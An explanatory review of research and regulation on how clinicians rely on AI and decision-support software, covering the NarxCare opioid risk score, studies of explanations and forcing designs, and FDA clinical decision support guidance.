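Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and some products show users these steps or a summary of them. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that this text can encourage users to defer to the model in two stages. First, phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make the software appear to reason. Second, if the reader also believes that AI is more knowledgeable or objective than she is, she has a reason to let its judgement replace her own.

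The argument is a plausible conjecture. The paper reports no new experiment, and Lack and colleagues say that visible reasoning does not necessarily increase deference. Some of their evidence concerns older kinds of explanation. They describe a study in children's medicine in which explanations conflicted with known medical facts, and some clinicians responded that "the model must know something I don't". This shows deference, but it doesn't show that prose causes more of it than a chart would. They also cite the antidepressant experiment as evidence that explanations lead people to follow wrong recommendations, but the difference in that experiment could easily have been chance.

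*Augmentation or erosion?* likewise says that fluent language could plausibly make automation bias more likely, but that the studies it covers did not test this. The skin experiment partly tested it, and the results support the concern for the public.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, however, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found that step-by-step explanations made radiologists more accurate. In their experiment, 101 American radiologists each reviewed 20 cases with scans. One group had no AI. GPT-4 gave the others either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw the diagnosis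 with little or no explanation.

Step-by-step reasoning also did not make radiologists more likely to accept mistakes. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, they followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the brief output. With the list of five diagnoses, they followed the top one 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list may look complete and discourage readers from thinking of a sixth possibility.

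Some of the radiologists' advantage came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it answered briefly. The advantage remained in one analysis that adjusted for this difference in accuracy, but it disappeared when the researchers compared only cases in which all three versions were right or all three were wrong. The 30.4% figure is based on only the four cases, out of 20, in which the step-by-step version was wrong.

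It is also unclear whether the radiologists used the reasoning to judge the diagnosis. They followed correct diagnoses 90.8% of the time when the step-by-step reasoning was correct and 94.0% of the time when it was faulty. They may have recognised the right diagnosis from the scan and paid little attention to the reasoning. That would be a sensible use of their expertise, but it is hard to reconcile with Spitzer and colleagues' view that the reasoning helped by letting radiologists check the model's logic.

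Lack and colleagues recommend actively discouraging people from asking models for reasons to show to users. The measured evidence doesn't justify going that far for clinicians. Leaving out the reasons would remove the cited facts along with the persuasive prose, and pharmacists need those facts to catch mistakes like the one about ramipril.

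## An opioid risk score read by prescribers and pharmacists in the United States

Prescribers and pharmacists in more than 20 US states already use NarxCare, software that shows a patient's risk score and the facts behind it on one screen. Made by the Kentucky company Bamboo Health (formerly Appriss), it draws on state databases where pharmacies record the opioids, sedatives, stimulants and other controlled drugs they dispense. NarxCare doesn't recommend confirming or rejecting a prescription, so the clinician must decide what the score means for the patient.

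State law often requires clinicians to check the database before they prescribe or dispense a controlled drug. Five of the six major pharmacy retailers use NarxCare, according to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Frequently Asked Questions*. Some published counts are much higher, such as the 52 of 54 monitoring programmes in *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024*. These counts may include states that use Bamboo Health to run the database but don't use NarxCare.

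### From a dispensing history to three digits

The screen typically shows three "Narx Scores" (for narcotics, sedatives and stimulants), an overdose risk score, and warnings when the patient passes a limit set by the state, such as a maximum number of prescribers. It also shows each prescription as a coloured bar on a graph and lists the drugs, prescribers and pharmacies. Patients can't open NarxCare, but they can ask the state for the records it uses.

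Narx Scores come from ranking and averaging, without machine learning. The software counts a patient's prescribers, pharmacies, doses and days of overlap between different prescribers' drugs, over four periods from two months to two years. It ranks each count from 0 to 99 against other patients in the state and averages the ranks across the four periods. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare User Manual* (2024) gives the example of a patient who has had 15 prescribers and used six pharmacies in two years. This patient gets 77 for prescribers, 61 for pharmacies, 84 for opioid dose, 0 for sedative dose and 57 for overlaps. Opioid dose counts three times and overlaps twice, so the weighted average is (77 + 61 + 3 × 84 + 0 + 2 × 57) ÷ 8 = 63. The software then appends the number of active opioid prescriptions as a last digit. This patient has two, so the score is 632.

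A patient who scores 629 therefore has almost the same ranking but nine active prescriptions. A score of 000 can mean either that the patient has had no such drugs or that data are missing. In Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023), a woman who has only ever had sedatives gets a narcotics score of 30. The company meant the score to remind readers that opioids and sedatives are dangerous together, but a pharmacist could easily take it as evidence of past opioid use.

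### The overdose score and its reasons

The overdose score uses a simple kind of machine learning. Bamboo Health fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to records from a Midwestern state for 2013 to 2016. The model compares a patient with people who died of an accidental overdose. Past treatment for opioid addiction has the largest weight in the current version (30%), followed by high-risk prescriptions such as fentanyl patches (19%), male sex (16%) and the number of pharmacies the patient has used (10%). Age counts for up to 6%.

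Next to the score, the screen lists "key contributing factors", such as the patient's age and sex and how many pharmacies the patient has used. This is only part of a local explanation, because it doesn't show how much each factor raised the patient's score. The manual gives the weights, but these are global, meaning they describe the model as a whole.

The manual blurs this difference. In one example, a 56-year-old man scores 320 after a single testosterone prescription. Bamboo Health attributes the score to his sex and age, and gives their "relative contribution" as 15.82% and 6.28%. Those are the global weights, and they add up to only 22%. If nothing else in his record raised his score, his sex and age must account for the whole rise, and a pharmacist who suspected opioid misuse because of the score would be reacting to those two facts.

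The weight for addiction treatment is just as easy to misread. Doctors prescribe buprenorphine and methadone to people with an opioid addiction partly to prevent overdoses. Past treatment is a sign that a patient has had a dangerous illness, but a clinician who thinks the treatment itself is dangerous might withhold the medicine that protects the patient.

Critics call NarxCare a black box, and Bamboo Health replies that it gives its clients the inputs and their weights. Anyone can read the list of inputs, the approximate weights and some sample ranking tables, but not the full formula that turns a record into an overdose score. The company says it matched the people who died with survivors of the same age and sex. Matching normally removes age and sex differences between the two groups, so it is unclear how the model learned to give male sex so much weight.

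Critics and the company also disagree about where the data come from. *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market*, an article on a website for pain patients, lists medical claims, health records and criminal history among the sources. Bamboo Health says NarxCare has never contained any of these. An older guidance sheet from Nevada's monitoring programme does describe one input besides dispensing data, a recorded past overdose, which automatically gave the patient a score of at least 991.

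### What the company says the score is for

Bamboo Health says NarxCare should prompt clinicians to look at the record more closely, and warns throughout the manual against using NarxCare as the "sole justification for providing or not providing medications". It also says the overdose score does not predict whether a patient will die of an overdose.

Earlier material was less cautious. Texas PMP's *Overdose Risk Score*, a tutorial for users in that state, presented the score as a measure of the risk of dying, and put patients scoring 900 or more at over 300 times the risk of those below 200. McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* that marketing material described the score as a way to raise awareness, while user guides recommended actions for particular score ranges. The 2024 manual still showed the label "Overdose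 Risk Score" on the screen, which partly excuses clinicians who treat the score as a prediction.

The warning against using the score as the sole justification still allows a pharmacist who already feels uneasy about a patient to refuse a prescription partly because of a high score. It also doesn't specify how much a score of 500 should add to her unease.

### True entries and false conclusions

Another of the manual's examples is a 36-year-old man with back pain who has seen 17 prescribers in a year and has a narcotics score of 671. The count of prescribers is correct, but it has several possible explanations. He may be collecting opioids from doctors who don't know about each other. Bamboo Health points out that he may instead attend a clinic with many doctors, or have no regular doctor and depend on urgent care.

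The rest of the screen can help tell these apart. A clinician can hover over each prescriber to see a full name and address, and 17 names at one address suggest a clinic. A patient who has moved should have one group of prescribers and pharmacies before the move and another after it. Cancer care is harder to recognise, because a surgeon, an oncologist and a pain specialist may all prescribe opioids from different addresses. The database contains no diagnosis, so the clinician has to ask the patient or call one of the doctors. A clinician who already suspects misuse may look no further than the count of 17, which would be confirmatory search.

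The best-known patient affected by NarxCare is Kathryn, whose gynaecologist stopped treating her because of it. Drugs for her pets had contributed to her high score, according to *Fighting Addiction or Denying Care?*, a summary of the 2021 *Wired* article about her. The AI Incident Database has a copy of the article.

When a vet prescribes a controlled drug for a pet, the database can list the prescription under the owner's name. NarxCare then counts the vet as another of the owner's prescribers and adds the animal's dose to the owner's. In the manual's sample table, going from one prescriber to two within two months raises the prescriber part of the ranking from 19 to 36. If the owner is taking a similar drug, the two prescriptions also count as an overlap because they come from different prescribers.

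A pharmacy did dispense the drugs, so the entries were accurate. The mistake was concluding that Kathryn had taken them. Looking up the prescriber or asking her one question could have prevented that mistake. Bamboo Health tells patients with incorrect data to contact the state, but that does little to help a patient whose doctor has misunderstood correct entries.

### Why most people with a high score will not die of an overdose

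Bamboo Health tested the current overdose score on a second state's records from 2017 to 2023. The first three columns show the company's rounded figures, and the last is calculated from them.

| Overdose score | Died of an overdose | Did not | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000–199 | 20 | 5,500 | 0.4% |
| 200–299 | 80 | 5,700 | 1.4% |
| 300–399 | 180 | 13,100 | 1.4% |
| 400–499 | 90 | 5,200 | 1.7% |
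| 500–999 | 30 | 1,700 | 1.7% |

About 98% of the people who scored 500 or more had not died of an overdose, though some may have survived one. Of the 400 people who died, 370 had scored below 500. The score separates patients below 200 from everyone else, but it barely distinguishes a patient at 250 from one at 450.

It did far better on the data used to build it, where about 10% of people scoring 500 to 599 had died, compared with 0.06% of those below 200. Models usually do worse on new data, and Bamboo Health notes that illegal opioids, which never appear in a pharmacy database, had also become a much larger cause of death by the time of the second test.

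The company nevertheless reports a precision of 73% for that test, which sounds as if 73 of every 100 people flagged had died. The figure fits a sample in which half had died. It is also hard to reconcile with the table. The company says the score flagged 75% of those who died and correctly cleared 73% of the others, but by the table, a cut-off of 300 would flag 75% of those who died and clear only 36% of the others.

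Suppose the reported rates are right anyway, and that 100 of 100,000 patients will die of an overdose in the next year. That is about three times the American rate in 2021, when 106,699 people died. The score would flag 75 of those 100 patients, but also 27% of the other 99,900, or about 26,970 people. Only about 1 in 360 of the patients flagged would die of an overdose. Angela Kilby, an economist who has studied such algorithms, compared the task to finding "a needle in a haystack" in Northeastern University's *Say Hello to Your Addiction Risk Score*.

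The score could still be useful in this example. People with a high score would be about eight times as likely to die as those without one. That may justify a conversation about safety or an offer of naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, since these would do little harm if the patient did not need them. Refusing treatment could leave thousands of people in pain for every few dozen at real risk, and might not protect even those few dozen.

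The rarity of the predicted outcomes also explains most of a recent finding against NarxCare. In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild the older version from its published inputs. Their models had a precision of between 1% and 32%, compared with the 75% that Bamboo Health reported, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the company may have used undisclosed inputs or processing. But their models predicted addiction treatment or opioid-related diagnoses instead of deaths, and these outcomes occurred in about 1% of patients in one dataset and about 11% in the other. With the error rates Bamboo Health published for the older version, precision would be about 3% in the first dataset and 27% in the second. So the low figures don't show that the company's model is worse than reported or that it has hidden inputs.

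The study most promoted by Bamboo Health tested the Narx Scores, not the overdose score. Researchers compared the scores of 1,523 people collecting opioids at 19 Kroger pharmacies in Ohio and Indiana with their answers to a World Health Organization questionnaire on substance use. Bamboo Health's *Peer-Reviewed Study Supports NarxCare as Effective Patient Screening Solution for Opioid Risk* (2022) describes the resulting thresholds for low, moderate and high risk as clinically useful for deciding who needs a closer look. The study supports using the scores to start a review, but it did not test whether they improved patients' outcomes.

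### Reported refusals and missing measurements

Other patients have described refusals like Kathryn's. In a KFF Health News story published by LAist, a woman waiting for a scan before a hip replacement recalled a man telling her, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics." Such reports show that some clinicians use the scores in ways the company warns against. They can't show how often this happens, because patients have no reason to contact a journalist when a pharmacist sees a high score, checks the record and dispenses the drug.

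McElfresh and colleagues found three public studies of the overdose score's accuracy, all from Ohio, Indiana and Michigan. The score predicted opioid problems to some extent, about as well as simpler warning signs. They found no study of whether NarxCare changed prescribing, refusals or overdoses. The US veterans' health service, however, had tested its own opioid risk tool in randomised evaluations. That tool also suggests ways to reduce the patient's risk, so clinicians have options besides refusing the prescription when a score is high.

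*Vigilant Algorithms and the Contagion of Risk in Automated Opioid Risk Assessment*, an ethnographic study from September 2026 based on interviews with clinicians and observation of clinics, helps explain why clinicians might refuse patients. It found that physicians felt their own reputations and careers depended on their patients' scores. Some rejected the scores, while others anticipated them or adapted them to their own way of working. A doctor who worries about an investigation may therefore refuse a patient even though she understands that the score is weak evidence, and a clearer explanation of the score would not change her decision.

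NarxCare's defenders argue that clinicians have to check the database anyway, and that a summary makes this easier. The Florida Department of Health's *About NarxCare* tells patients that the report highlights risk factors to help their provider understand the data more accurately. Daniel Wolfe, a critic, acknowledges in an interview with the Rockefeller Foundation that Bamboo Health is very clear that the software is a guide, but he complains that many doctors use the score as a pretext for reducing or stopping pain medicine.

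### The petitions to the Food and Drug Administration

In April 2023 the Center for U.S. Policy asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to treat NarxCare as a medical device and take it off the market. According to Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023), the center argued that the software had changed medical practice and denied patients treatment they might need. Bamboo Health describes NarxCare in its own documents as "intended to aid, not replace, medical decision-making". American law exempts some software that aids medical decisions from device regulation if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

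The FDA rejected the petition that July on procedural grounds, without deciding whether NarxCare is a medical device. *Hidden Formulas, High Stakes* (2025) reports that a group representing clinicians and pain patients then sought a formal review. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues wrote that NarxCare still avoided review before sale. The FDA does not appear to have published a decision on the group's request by December.

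## Redesigning explanations so that clinicians check them

As Kathryn's case showed, putting the facts on a screen doesn't ensure that a clinician looks at them. Practitioners also skipped or misapplied the explanations in Naiseh and colleagues' prescription-screening tool. *Explainable recommendation* describes how the team then asked eight other UK practitioners to redesign the tool.

All eight participants were doctors. This is a drawback because pharmacists usually do the screening, although the paper credits a few design ideas to pharmacists from the earlier study. The doctors met online in two groups of four, for about two hours per group. A researcher described the errors in the earlier study, and the doctors then discussed the tool, spent 40 minutes sketching their own versions and criticised one another's designs.

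### What the doctors asked for

Several doctors wanted less on the screen at once. One put a short written summary at the top and kept the local and counterfactual explanations underneath for anyone who wanted more detail. Six wanted to group related items, so that everything about a patient's smoking, for example, would appear as one value. Some wanted to choose the order of the items or hide the minor ones. One said he only needed to see reasons with an influence of 15% or more.

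The clinicians also wanted to question the tool. In one example, the tool would have accepted a prescription if the patient had smoked for 15 years and taken hormonal contraceptives for 13. A doctor asked whether it could ignore the contraceptives and explain again. Another wanted it to leave out cases from before 2010, because healthcare had changed since then.

Some sketches included cues to help a reader judge an explanation quickly. One doctor wanted a date on each past case, another wanted a sign that a medical expert had validated the explanation, and a third wanted a warning when the patient's profile might lack information.

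Two of these ideas would help with the hypothetical 72-year-old on a blood thinner. A date next to the kidney clearance of 58 would show that the test was eight months old. A pharmacist who asked a what-if question with a clearance of 47 would still see "confirm", which could show that the model's cut-off differs from the drug label's.

Hiding minor items could do harm in the same case. The four numbers in the local explanation add up to 0.70 if their signs are ignored. Kidney clearance accounts for 43% of that total, atrial fibrillation for 31%, the absence of interacting drugs for 14%, and age for 11%. A 15% threshold would remove the last two, including age, the only item that counted against "confirm". Grouping could also hide age, because a combined bar for clearance (+0.30) and age (−0.08) would show only +0.22.

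*Explainable recommendation* warns that this freedom of choice could bias how much people trust the tool. The pharmacist who looked for cases she remembered could fill the screen with them if she could also adjust what counts as a similar patient. One safeguard would be to let users rearrange the explanation but always show them the strongest evidence against the recommendation.

### Five principles

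The researchers drew five design principles from the two studies:

- Engagement: present the explanation in small pieces, and perhaps mention that other experts have used it to judge the recommendation.
- Challenging habits: change the routine, for instance by showing the explanation before the recommendation.
- Attention guidance: use colours, arrows and layout to lead the reader through the important parts.
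- Friction: slow the reader down, for instance with a warning after a very quick decision.
- Training and learning: teach people to interpret explanations, and let them keep notes and compare cases.

The researchers did not test any of these redesigns, and they acknowledge that some could backfire. A message that experts have used the explanation may sound like a reason to accept the recommendation. Arrows can cause a reader to skip the contrary evidence, and people who resent being slowed down may reject the tool altogether.

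The principles also conflict with what the doctors wanted. Many of the doctors' designs would have let them finish sooner, but friction would slow them down. A hospital needs a way to decide which delays are worth the time.

### When checking is cheaper than starting again

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it makes it easier for the reader to verify the recommendation.

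In the main example, software reports that a maze has a route from entrance to exit, and the reader has to decide whether that is true. Without an explanation, she must solve the maze herself or trust the software. If the software draws the route, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

Suppose a full check of a prescription takes two minutes and the software is right 85% of the time. If the explanation lets a pharmacist verify the recommendation in 20 seconds, she needs to do a full check only on the 15% that fail, and she averages 38 seconds per prescription. If verification takes 100 seconds, she averages 118 seconds and saves only two.

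Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier experiments. In eight of them, people given AI explanations did better than both people alone and the AI alone. In three of those eight, people also did better than both with only the recommendation and a confidence score, so the explanation may have added nothing. The other five were the only comparisons on the list in which Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation.

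The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. Their list also includes few medical studies. They count *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, the sepsis study, among the failures, although it had no agreed right answers and so couldn't have shown a success.

Feature importance often disappoints because it describes the model, and clinicians can't check it against the patient's record. For example, a bar labelled "kidney function +0.30" shows only how much kidney function affected the model's output. A pharmacist can check a line reading "kidney clearance 58, tested eight months ago" in seconds if it links to the result. She still won't know whether the dose is right, but she will know from the date that she needs a new blood test before she can rely on the AI's "confirm".

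Fok and Weld consider an explanation's faithfulness to the model largely irrelevant to a single decision. The kidney test supports their view, because its date matters for the patient even if the model gave the result little weight.

A valid route proves that the maze has a solution, but a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that it has none. This difference matters even more for prescriptions. One good reason, such as a platelet count below the protocol's limit, can be enough to reject a prescription, but no single fact can justify confirming one, because the pharmacist has to rule out every serious problem. An explanation for "confirm" would therefore need to list what the software had checked, with dates, and what it could not find. The doctor who asked for a warning about missing information was asking for part of this.

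### Deciding first, asking or waiting

Even an easy-to-verify explanation doesn't help a reader who skips it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether software could push people to think before accepting its advice. Their 199 participants were American lay people recruited online more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI correctly identified that ingredient in 75% of the meals. Two ordinary designs showed its suggestion and explanation immediately. Three "forcing" designs made people decide before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient and how often they followed the AI when it was wrong.

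| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right when the AI was right (estimate) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but people still did much worse on those meals than people without AI. On a stricter measure that also counted the choice of replacement, the reduction from 30% to 26% could be due to chance.

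Buçinca and colleagues give no figure for under-reliance, so the third row is a rough calculation from the other results. It suggests that forcing barely changed overall accuracy because people may have rejected more good advice as well as more bad advice. If that loss of good advice is real, forcing would do more harm than good once the AI was right more than about 80% of the time. But the loss is only about 5 points and could easily be chance.

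The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so a hospital might reasonably start with the one that takes the least time. A 30-second wait on each of 100 prescriptions would take 50 minutes. Asking a pharmacist to decide first adds little time if she would have made the full check anyway, but it removes most of the time saving if she was using the software to avoid that check.

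Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. Those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a hospital that chose a screen based on staff preference might pick the less safe one.

### Different explanations for different levels of trust

Slowing every reader down wastes the time of those who are already careful. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) instead varied the explanation based on how much the reader trusted the AI at that moment. They tested doctors on diagnosis and lay people on school science questions.

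Each doctor diagnosed 30 invented patients, choosing from four conditions. For each patient, the doctor made a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis and confidence, made a final choice, learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The simulated AI was right about 71% of the time.

Trust strongly affected what doctors did when they disagreed with the AI. When their trust was high, they switched to its wrong diagnoses 26% of the time, compared with 8% when trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

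The researchers then gave some participants a short argument for the AI's answer whenever their trust was 4 or lower, and others reasons why the answer might be wrong whenever their trust was above 8. Each version had either 20 doctors or 30 lay people. Across the tasks, supporting arguments reduced under-reliance at low trust by 13% to 31%, and counter-arguments reduced over-reliance at high trust by 10% to 23%. Doctors who saw supporting arguments every time made less accurate decisions than doctors who saw none.

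These results are among the most encouraging for clinicians, but the explanation may not be the only cause. Participants who saw a supporting argument also had to wait 15 seconds before making their final decision, and the comparison group didn't. In a separate test on lay people, a 10-second pause after the advice, with no explanation, reduced over-reliance when trust was high. A 10-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not reduce under-reliance, but it appeared before the advice, so people had nothing to consider yet.

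The method also requires a measure of how much the user trusts the AI. Five ways of estimating trust from the user's earlier decisions and the AI's record all performed poorly, so a hospital would have to ask pharmacists to rate their trust after every prescription. Their ratings would be based on less information than the doctors' were, because pharmacists rarely find out whether a decision was right.

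High trust may also be deserved. If the software is right 98 times out of 100, a pharmacist who rates her trust at 9 probably trusts it about the right amount, and a counter-argument would oppose good advice almost every time. Two pharmacists could also see opposite arguments about the same prescription, and neither argument would show what produced the recommendation. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the software is tracking their trust.

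### Clinicians questioning an interactive system

The UK doctors had wanted to ask the software questions. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) studied clinicians who could do so with a working system. The 16 participants came from Chinese kidney and obstetrics departments and included nurses and medical students. They estimated a dialysis patient's risk of dying within a year or a pregnant woman's risk of giving birth early, so the study did not involve prescriptions.

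The system, AICare, plotted each patient's risk over time. Clinicians could select a test result to see its history, inspect the values at any visit and read a summary written by a language model. Each clinician assessed five patients with AICare and five with a plain display of the same records.

Clinicians reported less mental workload with AICare (42 out of 100, compared with 47) and more confidence (3.7 out of 5, compared with 3.3), but there was no clear evidence that they became more accurate. The researchers compared accuracy for only eight of them, who were right in 29 of 40 cases with AICare and 25 of 40 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The study did not measure over-reliance or under-reliance.

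The system added little time on average. The 12 people with usable recordings took 118 seconds per case with it and 113 without it. The nine senior clinicians took 18 seconds longer with it and the three juniors 36 seconds less, though neither change was statistically significant. Seniors also inspected points on the risk curve more than three times as often as juniors. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as experts testing the AI's logic. That is plausible, but three juniors are too few to represent junior staff, and moving a cursor over a value doesn't prove that someone has checked it.

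Better evidence of checking comes from a chief physician who noticed that the written summary had flagged digestive disease when the recorded value was zero. She could catch the mistake because the summary contained a claim about the patient that she could compare with data on the same screen. Zhu and colleagues recommend linking every claim in such a summary to its source, like the dated link in the kidney example.

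### What training can and can't fix

Training takes clinicians' time beforehand rather than at every prescription. The trial in Pakistan had no untrained group, so it can't show whether 20 hours of training reduced over-reliance or under-reliance. Coaching may have reduced under-reliance in Nairobi, but Penda changed the software at the same time. Buçinca and colleagues cite research on medical diagnosis in which prompts at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than teaching clinicians about bias in advance.

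Narrower lessons may work better for some errors. A pharmacist could learn in a few minutes that 44% confidence in one of two answers is poor, or that she can't use a global chart to decide which checks to skip. She would still need time to read the explanation, and training wouldn't give her a test date that is missing from the screen.

### Dropping explanations in favour of testing

These mixed results support a more radical proposal. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues against relying on after-the-fact explanations to build users' trust in complex models. Experts would instead test the software's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify the software on that basis. The 49 authors include Melanie Pradier, who co-wrote the antidepressant study.

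Their main argument is that either an after-the-fact explanation is unfaithful to the original model to some degree, or nobody knows how faithful it is. Such explanations usually come from a second, simpler model or from estimates of how much each input mattered. If the simpler model matched the original exactly, the original would not have been a black box.

Suppose software checks 10,000 prescriptions and gets 200 wrong. The hospital finds that 300 of the prescriptions relied on kidney tests more than six months old, and that the software got 60 of those wrong. The error rate is 20% for those prescriptions and 1.4% for the rest. The hospital can then program the software to request a new test whenever the last one is too old, which is far more reliable than depending on every pharmacist to notice the date.

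Some clinicians also seem to care more about accuracy than about explanations. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed 14 Australian intensive care doctors and nurses in 2024, showing them alerts about deteriorating patients with two explanations that disagreed about the main causes. The disagreement did not greatly concern participants as long as the alert was accurate. They valued explanations when a tool was new, but less once they knew it. But every alert in the exercise was correct, so the interviews don't show how these clinicians would have caught a wrong one.

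Testing can't replace the check on each patient. In the invented hospital, the new rule would deal with the 60 errors caused by old tests, but 140 others would remain among 9,700 prescriptions, perhaps with nothing in common. Someone would still have to find them, and seeing the facts behind each recommendation would help. Monitoring also depends on people discovering errors. If a pharmacist reports that the software has mistaken two ramipril tablets for a duplicate, the hospital can look for the same error in other records.

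The argument about faithfulness also does not apply to every explanation. When an explanation links to a blood test, a pharmacist can verify its claim about the patient without knowing how the model works. Afroogh and colleagues themselves exempt models that people can interpret directly, and they accept that explanation tools are useful for finding faults in software. Fok and Weld likewise think explanations may be better suited to auditing and repairing a model than to supporting individual decisions.

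Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, add that experiments which only count accepted and rejected recommendations can miss other benefits. A wrong diagnosis from the AI may still prompt a doctor to order a useful test, and clinicians may use explanations to talk to patients or justify a decision to colleagues. Sivaraman and colleagues base this on design research and their own experience, and don't measure how much patients gain. But a pharmacist who questions a dose has to give the prescriber a reason. An explanation that the last kidney test is eight months old gives the prescriber a reason to order another one, which a bar labelled "kidney function" doesn't do.

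## Rules that rely on clinicians reviewing the software's reasons

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The European Union has no such exemption, and its AI Act will require developers to design for human review as well as meet the medical device rules.

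### Four conditions for the American exemption

The exemption applies to individual functions, so one product can contain an exempt interaction checker and a regulated dosing model. An exempt function has to meet all four of these conditions:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
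3. It supports or provides recommendations to a healthcare professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, is not legally binding.

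FDA considers a single potassium result medical information, but it considers readings from a continuous glucose monitor a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device. Repeated blood tests are harder to classify. FDA counts a series of results over 24 hours for troponin, a marker of heart damage, as a pattern, but it accepts software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several options for fluids. A tool that tracks a patient's kidney tests is therefore probably acceptable.

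### What clinicians must be able to review

FDA recommends that developers describe the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the information it needs. They should also explain in plain language how they built and tested it, so that a clinician can judge whether the data they used represent her own patients. This information can go in the labelling, such as a user manual. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and anything unknown, such as missing or unexpected values.

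One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up for patients with chronic lung disease, based on their age and how far they walk each day. It meets the review condition partly because it shows the date of the walking measurement. By that standard, a screen that shows a kidney clearance of 58 for the invented 72-year-old on a blood thinner would not meet the condition if it omitted the date of the test.

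Clinicians can have access to the software's reasons without understanding them, or understand them without using them. FDA covers access in detail. It also says the information should make sense to the intended user, and that some developers may need to run usability tests. But it does not ask developers to show that clinicians use the reasons to catch wrong recommendations. In the UK think-aloud study, clinicians skipped or misapplied the explanation in 54% of encounters, even though every explanation was on the screen.

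In *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures*, the lawyers Evans and Ossorio (2018) asked whether the Act's condition was a workable standard and whether such software could give reasons a doctor can understand.

FDA insists on review mainly because of automation bias, which it argues grows when a decision is urgent because the user has no time to consider other information. Software intended for time-critical decisions therefore fails the review condition, however good its explanations are. One of FDA's examples is software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm. A tool that recommends the next hour's vasopressor dose would almost certainly fail too, even though intensive care doctors in the Imperial simulation stopped most of the grossly unsafe doses.

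It is less clear how the time limit applies to a busy pharmacy. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that FDA has not defined "time-critical". FDA also assumes, in its examples of acceptable software, that the professional will have enough time and training to study the guidelines or research behind a recommendation. But the pharmacists in Shanghai spent only about a minute on each prescription with the model's help. A developer can intend its software for unhurried review and still sell it to a pharmacy whose staff don't have time to review recommendations that way.

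There is a reasonable case for FDA's approach. Testing software before sale can't reveal that a particular patient's kidney result is eight months old, but a clinician can check the record. The exemption also gives developers a reason to disclose what their software uses. However, a developer could avoid regulation by adding a readable explanation that doesn't help clinicians notice errors.

### From the 2022 guidance to the January 2026 revision

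The current text is more permissive than FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), mainly in how it treats software that gives only one answer.

| Issue | 2022 version | January 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Makes the software a device | FDA won't enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
| A risk score for a specific disease | Makes the software a device | FDA won't enforce device rules for some longer-term scores, but will for a score covering the next 24 hours |
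| Urgent decisions | Fail both the recommendation and review conditions | Mainly a matter for the review condition, which they still fail |
| Account of how the software works | A summary of its logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, sufficient for the intended user |

FDA first issued the revision on 6 January. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, presented it as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Covington notes that FDA has not changed its interpretation of the law on single recommendations. Single recommendations still fail the condition, but FDA has chosen not to enforce the rule in some cases. It could start enforcing it again without new legislation.

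The 2022 version justified its stricter line by arguing that people are more likely to accept a single answer than to choose carefully from a list. FDA dropped that argument in 2026. The evidence for it was thin, and both versions of the guidance cite only one paper on automation bias, from a 2004 aeronautics conference. In the Senate HELP Committee's *Letter to FDA on clinical decision support* (2024), a senator asked what evidence on automation bias the agency had reviewed and whether it had any reports of harm to patients.

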